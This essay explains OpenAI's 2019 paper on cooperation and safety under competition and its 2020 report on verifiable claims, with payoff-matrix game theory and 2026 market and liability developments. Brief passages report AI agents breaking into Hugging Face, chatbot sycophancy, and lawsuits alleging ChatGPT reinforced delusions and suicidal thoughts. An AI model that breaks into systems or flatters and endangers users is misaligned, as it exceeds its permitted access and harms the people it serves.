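# OpenAI's policy research on cooperation and verifiable claims in AI development, 2019–2020

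## What did OpenAI's policy researchers publish in 2019 and 2020?

Members of OpenAI's policy staff published two papers on AI safety in 2019 and 2020. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like, and asked what would help them cooperate. Nine months later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) described ten ways to let outsiders check what AI developers say about their work in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

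At the time, OpenAI was a research laboratory with no products to sell. It was founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, an OpenAI co-founder's 2018 statement to Congress, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In March 2019 the nonprofit set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their stake.

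The reason for the change was the price of compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations. According to Brockman, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, supercomputers and staff. Few companies can pay for runs of that size. The term "frontier developer" now refers to a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its day.

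OpenAI LP had around 100 employees in three areas: capabilities (getting AI systems to do more), safety (keeping those systems in line with human values) and policy (working out how to govern them). Brockman described the policy team's job as studying the social challenges of AGI and informing policymakers. Its staff had worked with outside researchers on a 2018 report about how malicious actors might misuse AI. They also helped with the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects figures on the field's progress. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, and Askell and colleagues cited the decision as an experiment in responsible publication.

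The group had a steady interest in measurement. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a House subcommittee that nobody could say how fast self-driving cars were improving because the companies kept their performance figures secret. He wanted Congress to consider putting one agency in charge of the government's work on measuring AI, and thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was a logical choice.

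In 2019 NIST asked the public what standards AI needed. OpenAI (2019) replied on 10 June that technical groups did not yet agree on what would count as a standard for assuring that an AI system is safe. It proposed that NIST build an "AI Safety Testbed" with its own computing cluster, a small robotics facility and a suite of test software open to everyone, including industry. The suite might include virtual worlds like those in one of OpenAI's unpublished projects, which are full of hazards and require a simulated agent to learn a task without doing damage along the way. If the field settled on a common set of these worlds, a company could test the software for a factory robot in them before using it.

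OpenAI also asked NIST for a standard on forecasts of AI progress, because officials had no good way to weigh the views of experts who disagreed. A well-formed forecast would give the probability of an unambiguous event happening by a deadline, and forecasters would earn a track record by scoring well on past forecasts. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead on international standards. It suspected that developers would have to apply many safety techniques while building a system, not after finishing it. These modest requests rest on an assumption shared by the two longer documents, that companies and governments can hardly agree on safe conduct without common ways of measuring it.

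### The 2019 paper: competition and safety

In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield published "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development." Askell is a philosopher, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, advised OpenAI on policy. A firm that sells dangerous products loses customers, pays damages and attracts regulators, so it has selfish reasons to take care. Askell and her colleagues think AI companies have the same reasons in a weaker form, because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, the harm may fall on people who never bought anything, and there was little regulation aimed at AI in 2019.

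Competition further weakens a company's incentive to invest in safety. Testing takes time and money, and if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, a company that stops to test may lose its place. Askell and colleagues use "responsible development" to mean building AI whose risks, and the evidence about them, most people would find acceptable. Companies face a collective action problem if they would all prefer an industry that develops responsibly, but each expects to fall behind if it does so while its rivals do not. Askell and colleagues compare this to pollution, among other examples. A company cooperates, in their sense, if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it can still compete as hard as it likes on everything else.

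Five factors, on their analysis, make cooperation more likely:

- high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate too;
- shared upside, a large gain for everyone if all cooperate;
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates while its rivals do not;
- low advantage, a small gain for a company that exploits the others' caution;
- shared downside, a heavy loss for everyone if nobody cooperates.

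From these they derive four strategies. Companies and others can correct false beliefs about AI development, such as the belief that its risks are safe to ignore. They can do research together on shared problems, for example by creating common benchmarks or sharing datasets for safety work. They can open more of their development to oversight by explaining why they release or withhold a model, letting visitors into the lab, or paying people who find flaws. And they can reward high standards and penalise low ones through public praise and criticism, financial or legal measures, or early access to the newest computing hardware.

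Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether competition in AI will produce a collective action problem, and they do not predict that rivals will cut safety spending in turn. They concede that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, which would make speed less important and reduce the temptation to skimp on safety. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. In OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Clark go a little further, writing that collective action problems "may be a principal source of policy challenges" as AI grows more powerful.

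### The 2020 report: ten ways to check a claim

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. Brundage and colleagues thought the principles were a good start but had limited value, because outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. This difficulty fed accusations of "ethics washing". They compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft makers because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, rather than because of publicity about safety.

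The report centres on verifiable claims, which are precise enough to be falsified and can be supported or challenged with evidence and arguments. For example, a statement that a named outside body tested a model for a given kind of failure before release qualifies because someone could find out that it is untrue, while "We take safety seriously" hardly does. The report uses "mechanism" for any process, system or approach that provides evidence about behaviour, and it recommends ten, grouped by whether they work through institutions, software or hardware.

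| Group | Mechanism | What Brundage and colleagues recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party audits | A task force to study how to conduct and fund independent checks on AI systems |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers should search their own systems for flaws as an attacker would, and share their methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try out rewards for people who find and report flaws |
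| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers should tell one another and the public more about AI failures |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should develop requirements for records that let investigators trace the history of a safety-critical system |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into the inner workings of models, with a view to risk assessment and audits |
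| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools that protect the data behind AI systems, and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips |
| Hardware | Precise compute measurement | At least one lab should estimate in great detail the compute that a single project uses |
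| Hardware | Compute for academia | Governments should fund far more computing power for university researchers, so that they can test industry's claims |

The report has 59 authors from about 30 organisations, including universities, think tanks, Google and Intel. Ten gave OpenAI as an affiliation, including Askell, Hadfield and Clark. Five people led the writing: Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, and Jasmine Wang, who did part of the work while at OpenAI. The ideas came largely from a workshop in April 2019. Only the five lead authors endorsed the whole text; the others contributed ideas or work to some part of it.

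In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues cite the 2019 paper when they argue that if developers' claims were easier to verify, there would be less pressure "to cut corners for the sake of gaining a competitive edge". A company that cannot see whether a rival really tests its systems has to guess. If it guesses that the rival is skimping, its own caution may seem to give the rival an advantage. In the 2019 paper's terms, trust is the probability that one company assigns to another's cooperation, and evidence about the other's conduct can raise it. One of the questions at the front of the 2020 report comes from a developer in this position, who wants to know whether competitors will follow best practices.

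The 2020 report therefore develops the third of the 2019 strategies, openness to oversight, for which the earlier paper had offered little more than a list of examples. Askell and colleagues had mostly asked how companies could reassure each other, whereas the 2020 report is equally for users who want to know whether a translation service keeps documents private and regulators who have to reconstruct a crash. The researchers do not think verification is enough. They note that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

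In April 2020, OpenAI published a post alongside the report, in which it promised further research with the co-authors and said it "will be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future". It did not specify which ones or when. That is a weak claim by the report's own standard, since almost any later action could satisfy it.

### Where the authors went

Members of the group began leaving within the year. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project. The project became Anthropic, which now competes directly with OpenAI. Clark co-founded it and Askell joined, so people who had written together about trust between rival companies now worked for competitors.

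Hadfield stayed on as an adviser until 2023 and, according to Hadfield's professional biography, is now a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Much of Hadfield's work concerns "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private regulators compete to achieve them. Both documents mention the idea.

Krueger resigned on 14 May 2024. According to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), she decided to resign a few hours before she heard that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, were leaving too. She shared their concerns and also asked for better decision-making, accountability, transparency and documentation at the company, which are close to the subjects of the report she had helped write four years earlier.

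Brundage stayed longest of the main OpenAI authors, first on the Policy team, then as head of Policy Research, and finally as senior adviser on "AGI readiness", or how prepared the company and the world are for much more capable systems. He left in October 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported the news alongside new questions about the company's culture and direction. Brundage's own account, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, is friendlier. He credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, and says he left because of limits on what he could publish and because he wanted to be independent of the industry. He also judged that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. The post repeats, almost unchanged, the 2019 argument that people expect others to cut corners and cannot find out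 whether they do, which gives them more reason to cut corners themselves. He has since founded an institute to promote outside auditing of AI developers.

OpenAI split up his team. The economists moved under the company's new chief economist, the remaining staff went to various other teams, and a new Mission Alignment team under the researcher Joshua Achiam took over some projects. That team lasted less than two years. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that its seven members had gone to other teams and that Achiam had become "chief futurist". By August, Achiam, the head of safety systems and the head of ethics had all left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Sales and operations executives left in the same period, and one of Axios' sources attributed the turnover to underperforming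 leadership.

OpenAI's policy work continues under other people. 徐 (2026) reports in *OpenAI权力洗牌* that the company hired Dean Ball in July 2026 to lead a new "strategic futures" team. Ball is a former White House adviser who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan. The team's work ranges from proposals for legislators to questions inside the lab, such as where regulation might limit models that improve themselves.

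## Why might rival companies spend too little on safety?

The 2019 definition of responsible development covers both a system's risks and the evidence about them, so a model that has hurt nobody can still fail to meet it if its developer hardly tested it. The tolerable level of risk depends on how severe the harm could be, and is very low for irreversible catastrophes. Responsibility comes in degrees, but Askell and colleagues treat it as yes-or-no to keep the argument simple.

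A responsible developer tests its system for safety and security, studies the likely social effects before release, and is willing to delay or abandon a project that falls short. Safety means the system reliably works as intended, and security means attackers cannot easily misuse or subvert it. The definition also covers "structural risks", which are harms that come from neither accidents nor misuse, such as widespread job losses or a higher chance of war.

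Developing AI responsibly takes money and time, and it restricts what a company can sell. Limiting the speed of a self-driving car makes it safer but less useful. A company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties gives up the revenue. A cautious company can also lose its lead over competitors. The first company to build something can protect it with patents or secrecy, make it hard for customers to leave, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals. Askell and colleagues think that a responsible company may never recover these costs through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

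### The usual reasons to make a product safe

Companies in most industries invest in safety because of the market, liability law and regulation. If a market worked well, and the company and its customers knew exactly how dangerous a product was, economists would expect the company to spend the socially optimal amount on safety. Customers would avoid a risky product or pay less for it, and accidents would damage the company's reputation. Real customers know less, so liability law makes companies compensate the people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards or require companies to inform buyers.

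Even well-informed customers do not protect everyone. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Drivers can choose a different car, but pedestrians have no control over which cars drivers buy. Economists call harm to people outside a sale a negative externality, and companies tend to do too little to prevent it unless a court or regulator makes them pay.

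Facial recognition has the same problem. Microsoft warned in 2018 that people could use the technology to violate privacy or suppress political speech. A company might prefer to sell a version that nobody can misuse, but if it is not liable for misuse, the safeguards may cost more than they are worth to it. Microsoft therefore asked for regulation that would require every company to invest in safeguards.

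### Why these reasons may be weaker for AI

Askell and colleagues give five reasons to doubt that these incentives are strong enough in AI. One is that buyers know little. Passengers cannot judge the software that helps fly their plane, and buyers of AI are in a similar position. Most modern AI relies on neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following rules a person wrote, and even experts struggle to explain their decisions. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but they and the public would be exposed in the meantime, and some failures may be irreversible.

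Developers and regulators do not know enough about the risks of AI systems either. Nobody can try every possible input to a large model, so a company may sincerely believe its system is safe and spend too little on checking. A regulator who cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient. This helps explain why OpenAI's policy team kept asking governments for better measurement.

Much of the harm also falls on third parties. Some courts use software to score how risky it would be to release an accused person before trial, and biased scores hurt the accused rather than the court that bought the software. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that it is hard to hold any one company responsible. A large disaster could cost more than the company or its insurer can pay, which gives the company little financial reason to limit the damage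 beyond that point. Some of the harm may also fall on future generations, who cannot sue.

Writing good rules for AI is difficult because regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology. AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, so governments with strict rules may loosen them to compete for these companies. Rules written after accidents may also come too late, since AI systems can act faster than people can intervene. Trading algorithms have already caused sudden market crashes in this way.

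The last reason depends on a hypothesis that was speculative in 2019, that AI might progress in sudden leaps. Askell and colleagues consider a company whose system for cyberattack and defence is more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. The company could undermine its competitors or seize resources, so it would have little need to please customers, and courts might be unable to enforce a judgment against it. Safeguards would therefore have to be in place before anyone built such a system. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress could cause the same problem without a sudden leap, because courts and regulators would fall behind.

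### How a race pushes safety spending down

None of these weaknesses depends on competition. A company certain to be first would still invest in safety, but only as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile. Competition gives companies a reason to spend less than that.

A company that wants the best return will move money from testing to development whenever the next dollar would earn more in development. If coming first is worth more than coming second, rivals make speed more valuable, and some testing that used to be worth the money no longer is. This holds even if testing speeds up development, as long as other uses of the money speed it up more.

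One company's cuts put pressure on the others. Suppose two companies each plan nine months of development and three months of testing, and expect to finish together. One drops a month of testing to finish first. The other sees that it will lose and drops two months. After a few more rounds, both release after about nine months with hardly any testing. They still finish together, but both products are now more dangerous. This can happen even if neither company sees the other's budget, because each can act on what it expects the other to do. Askell and colleagues take this "race to the bottom" from a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

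Companies may not cut safety spending to zero, because each cut raises the chance that the winner's system will fail and the winner will lose money, customers and reputation. In a bad case, companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth it. A company might even release a system it considers worse than having built nothing, if it thinks a rival's victory would hurt it more.

Drug companies also gain by getting to market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies pay for most of the harm that unsafe medicines cause. Together these forces set a minimum level of safety that the public and regulators generally find acceptable, and companies compete above it. If this is right, how far AI companies would cut safety depends on how serious the five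 weaknesses are. But they admit that trying to build a large lead may instead be a poor strategy in races like this, or that there may be some unidentified reason not to cut safety, which could also apply to AI.

Some collective action problems benefit the public. In a price war, companies lower their prices because their rivals do, and they all earn thinner profits while customers pay less. A race in which companies cut back on safety has the same structure, except that the public bears some of the harm. Price competition has already benefited AI customers. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The rivalry that made models so much cheaper could also put a company at a disadvantage if it stops to test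 them.

### Is it worth being first?

The argument depends on a lead being valuable. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clearer.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" concedes that the race between companies may never end. Some writers have imagined that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful system will win for good, but the case for this was speculative in 2019. Companies might instead keep racing to stay ahead of one another. The argument that competition leads them to spend too little on safety still holds in such a race if being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are competing, and no leader is entrenched. A company with a very large lead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

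Since 2023, the market has looked much more like an endless race than one with a finish line. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically keeps its place for only a few months. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI seemed unstoppable until autumn 2025, then Google became the company to beat, and by spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of what companies spend on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%.

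It is less clear how easily customers leave. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users of AI chatbots, who had used an average of 2.83 platforms. Only 17.6% had used just one. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so most people probably try fewer. Businesses are more loyal. In *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, only 11% of business teams had changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Businesses tend to add new providers rather than replace old ones, so a company may keep the customers it gained while it had the best model, even after losing its lead.

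*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that American AI companies benefit from being first because users have built up chat histories and personal settings that are hard to move. Its evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, handled about 80% of the text processed there. Customers chose them even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while open models, which anyone can download and run, cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well.

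That may not be good evidence of switching costs, since OpenRouter exists partly to make switching easy. Customers may instead be willing to pay a lot for slightly better performance. This would also support the 2019 argument, because even a small lead would then be valuable. But there are limits to what customers will pay. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek because the price difference was so large.

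If a lead lasts only a few months, three months of extra testing could use up most of it. But a company that falls behind can hope to catch up with its next model, so losing the lead may not be a disaster. None of these studies measured how many customers a company loses by releasing a model a few months late, which is the most important missing evidence for this argument. The OECD also warns that user data, AI that helps to improve itself, and control of scarce chips could all give today's leaders a permanent advantage.

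Askell and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that companies care only about profit, although they do not believe this. Companies consist of people, many of whom care about the effects of their work, and Askell and colleagues think such motives almost always favour caution. The assumption lets them study a kind of worst case, but they warn that it can be self-fulfilling. A company that thinks its rivals care only about money will expect them to cut corners, which makes its own caution look pointless. Askell and colleagues may be too confident in other motives, though, because people who sincerely believe that a rival would build something dangerous have a moral reason to hurry as well as a commercial one.

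### Will customers pay for safety?

Customers can reward safe products only if they care about safety and can recognise it. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the amount economic theory recommends, and people who chose to use the personalised AI tended to bid more than that. So people will pay for safety when it is guaranteed. But real labels cannot offer a perfect guarantee, and data leaks are easier to understand than most risks of a complex model.

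A survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. But among those who would pay something, trust was not significantly linked to how much they would pay. A company with a trustworthy reputation might therefore gain customers without being able to charge them more. The survey cannot establish whether trust makes people willing to pay, and people can trust a company that does not deserve it.

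Companies might also be tempted to make their models worse if customers like them that way. Many researchers worry about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots, using 1,500 people who made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving. Some discussed their decisions with an ordinary chatbot and others with one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were somewhat less willing to use it again. The researchers also compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

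This supports the case for a market incentive, but it does not show that customers demand better models. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much flattery as users want. Users can also notice flattery during a conversation, but they cannot see whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon. Askell's team worried most about hidden risks like this.

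### Can the courts make unsafe AI expensive?

Liability has changed more than customer demand. In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. In June, Florida became the first state to sue the company, and it wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. By then OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

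Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also allege that it rushed from one model to the next without enough testing, which is very close to what one would expect from the 2019 argument. No court has yet decided whether this allegation is true. Texas has made similar claims under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

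Suits over false claims may not have quite the effect Askell's team intended, because a company can protect itself from them by promising less instead of testing more. Product liability would be a more direct incentive, since it concerns the harm itself, though the law is unsettled. Stan notes that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. But according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, courts have not adopted any general rule about what AI companies owe their users or what makes a chatbot defective. The parties in one prominent case, against the chatbot company Character Technologies, settled before the court could rule on these questions.

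Third parties may find it even harder to win in court. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees, people who never bought the product will bear this kind of harm, as Askell's team feared.

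To change this, a group of Republican and Democratic senators has proposed holding the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

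The European Commission proposed liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, partly to make the European Union more competitive. That looks like the regulatory competition anticipated in the 2019 paper. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to bring the rules back (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens were in favour, while the centre-right thought the EU's AI Act was enough.

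The European Union has a new general law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets any injured person claim compensation, including people who never bought or used it. Because it can be hard to prove that a complex system is defective, companies may have to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect once the claimant has shown that one is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

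The directive addresses several but not all of the weaknesses Askell's team described. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not a general loss of trust in online information. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Neural networks are still hard to interpret, so AI companies may well try to use this defence.

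## When does it pay a company to cooperate with its rivals?

Customers, courts and regulators affect what a company gains by being careful, but its best choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Askell and colleagues model both influences using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their model, two AI companies can each cooperate, by investing enough in safety, or defect, by failing to. The letters in the table stand for what each outcome is worth to one of the companies, and a higher value is better.

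| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| The company cooperates | a | b |
| The company defects | c | d |

The company's payoff is *a* if both companies are careful, *b* if it is careful and loses ground to a careless rival, *c* if it is careless and gains ground on a careful rival, and *d* if both are careless. Each payoff is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so *c* already includes the chance of an accident or a lawsuit.

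The company cannot be sure what its rival will do, so it assigns a probability p to the rival cooperating. On average, cooperating is then worth pa + (1 − p)b, and defecting is worth pc + (1 − p)d. It pays to cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The rival makes the same calculation with its own payoffs and estimate. If both companies should defect under the rule, although each would prefer a to d, they have a collective action problem.

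### How much trust does a company need?

Askell and colleagues write that each company has a "trust threshold", but they give no formula for it. One follows from their rule. Grouping the terms gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). The left side is what the company gains by cooperating with a cooperative rival, a − c, multiplied by the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by cooperating with a rival that defects, d − b, multiplied by the chance of that. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, solving for p gives the threshold:

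p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

Suppose a = 8, b = 0, c = 6 and d = 4. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains a company 2 if its rival cooperates and loses it 4 if the rival defects, so p* is 4/6, or two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate does better on average by defecting (5.2 against 4.8). At 70%, it does better by cooperating (5.6 against 5.4). Whether two companies have a collective action problem can therefore depend entirely on what they believe about each other, even when the payoffs stay the same. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together. If one leaves to chase a hare, the other gets nothing.

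With more than two companies, the requirement can be much stricter. If even one careless rival could take the lead, a company needs all its rivals to cooperate. Suppose it has four rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of cooperating. The chance that all four will cooperate is about 66%, just under the threshold.

Each of the five factors in the 2019 paper changes one term of the rule.

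| Factor | Change in the example | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | p rises | Still 2/3, but the company is closer to it |
| Shared Upside | a rises from 8 to 10 | 1/2 |
| Low Exposure | b rises from 0 to 2 | 1/2 |
| Low Advantage | c falls from 6 to 4 | 1/2 |
| Shared Downside | d falls from 4 to 2 | 1/2 |

With larger changes, it matters which payoff moves. If b rises or d falls by 4, the company loses nothing by cooperating alone, so the threshold drops to zero. If a rises or c falls by 4, the threshold drops only to 2/5. In this example, protecting a cautious company from careless rivals encourages cooperation more than increasing its reward for success.

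European rules on electronics provided that kind of protection, and OpenAI uses them to illustrate Low Exposure. Manufacturers had to stop using lead solder if they wanted to sell in the European Union. A manufacturer that complied lost little if a rival did not, because the rival could not sell there. USB connectors illustrate Low Advantage, since a company that ignores the standard makes plugs that fit almost no other devices. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates Shared Downside. It hurt the whole industry's reputation, and the nuclear companies responded by setting up and paying for their own safety inspectorate.

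In a footnote, Askell and colleagues appear to swap b and c. They write that a company's incentive to cooperate grows as c rises and as b falls, which would mean that companies become more careful when they gain more from cheating. Their rule and their list of factors both imply the opposite. The slip is in both the PDF and the web version, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

### When trust does not help

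If c is 10, a company does better by defecting whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival cooperates, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival defects. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. No amount of trust is enough here, because a company that was certain its rival would cooperate would still gain by defecting.

Only a change in the payoffs can help. If a company that exploits a careful rival faces a penalty of 4, c falls back to 6 and the trust threshold is two-thirds again. A penalty of 4 for every company that defects, whatever its rival does, is more effective. It also lowers d from 4 to 0, which makes cooperating the better choice at any level of trust above zero. But a company will weigh a penalty by its chance of getting caught. If regulators catch only half of the companies that defect, the penalty has to be 8 to have the same effect.

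In other cases, more trust makes cooperation less attractive. Let a = 6, b = 3, c = 8 and d = 0. Cooperating is worth 3 + 3p on average and defecting is worth 8p, so cooperating is better only if p is below 3/5. These could be the payoffs if one careful company were enough to prevent a disaster that would ruin both. Each would rather the other be careful, and the surer it is that the other will be, the less it needs to spend. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game. Askell and colleagues mention this exception only in footnotes, but it may be important for safety research, because once a company publishes a fix for a common flaw, its rivals can use it without paying for the work.

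Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy AGI, where a failure by either would harm both equally, and finds that making the catastrophe worse does not deter them. The payoff table can explain this result and also why a shared downside can encourage cooperation. If any careless company can cause a disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 2, then b, c and d all fall by 2. A company that is sure its rival will defect compares only b with d, and the difference between them has not changed. A company that thinks its rival might cooperate also compares a with c, and c is now lower, so in the Stag Hunt example the threshold for cooperating falls from two-thirds to one-half. Tan's rivals are already racing, and each assumes the other will continue. Fear of a common disaster can therefore support cooperation, but it may do little once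 companies expect each other to defect.

### What changes when companies meet again

AI companies release new models every few months, so they face the same choice repeatedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a company that exploits a careful rival gains 2 today. If the rival then stops cooperating, the company gets 4 instead of 8 in each later round, so it loses more in one such round than it gained. Companies have more reason to cooperate when they hope a rival will return the favour and fear that it will retaliate if they defect. Repetition can therefore turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something more like a Stag Hunt, so Askell and colleagues think that tables showing a single choice make the problem look harder than it is.

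Trust has a slightly different meaning in a repeated game. The company must believe that its rival will probably cooperate if it cooperates, and will probably defect if it defects. It has no reason to cooperate if the rival never retaliates or cannot tell what the company is doing. The company must also expect that retaliation will remain possible. If one company could build a lead that nobody could close, or if progress became too fast for rivals to respond, the race would look more like a single round, and the temptation to defect would return.

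Trust can also grow or collapse over time. If one company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has reason to trust it more in return, and a visible loss of trust can make the rival less trusting too. Changes in the payoffs also affect trust. If both companies learn that accidents would hurt them more, each has more reason to be careful and to expect the other to be careful. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness, since one mistake or misunderstanding could otherwise start a cycle of distrust that neither company wants.

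They admit that their analysis has limits. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, whereas real companies can invest a little more or a little less. If a company cuts its testing from three months to two, its rival has to decide whether this counts as defecting. The analysis also assumes that companies defect on purpose. Some may do so without realising it, and a penalty is less likely to deter a company that believes it is already careful. Finally, the analysis assumes that the two companies in the table understand each other's actions and promises perfectly. Real agreements on safety may be so vague that nobody can say when a company has broken one. A forgiving company would then find it hard to tell an honest mistake from cheating, and a dishonest rival could take advantage of this.

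### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Askell and colleagues name the factors that each of their four strategies should improve. They expect each strategy to improve at least one factor substantially and to do little harm to the others.

Correcting false beliefs can change how companies see any of the payoffs. A company that wrongly thinks it can ignore safety risks will overestimate c and d, because it leaves out the accidents that carelessness may cause. Askell and colleagues also want companies to think less about relative gains. Suppose a company in the Stag Hunt example cares only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. If both cooperate, the difference is 8 − 8 = 0, and if both defect it is also 0. If the company defects alone, the difference is 6, and if it cooperates alone, the difference is −6. This company will always defect, although it could earn twice as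 much if both cooperated. However, caring about relative gains may not always be a mistake, because companies have good reason to do so if customers and investors reward whoever is ahead, as the argument about racing assumes.

A company's beliefs about its rivals affect p, how likely it thinks they are to cooperate. Askell and colleagues give the example of the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement whose many signatories promised to avoid an arms race. A public statement can show each company that the others share its concerns, and that they know it shares theirs. Hostile talk about rivals can reduce trust, and may come true if companies act on it. Accurate information can also reduce trust, if a company learns that its rivals are less careful than it thought.

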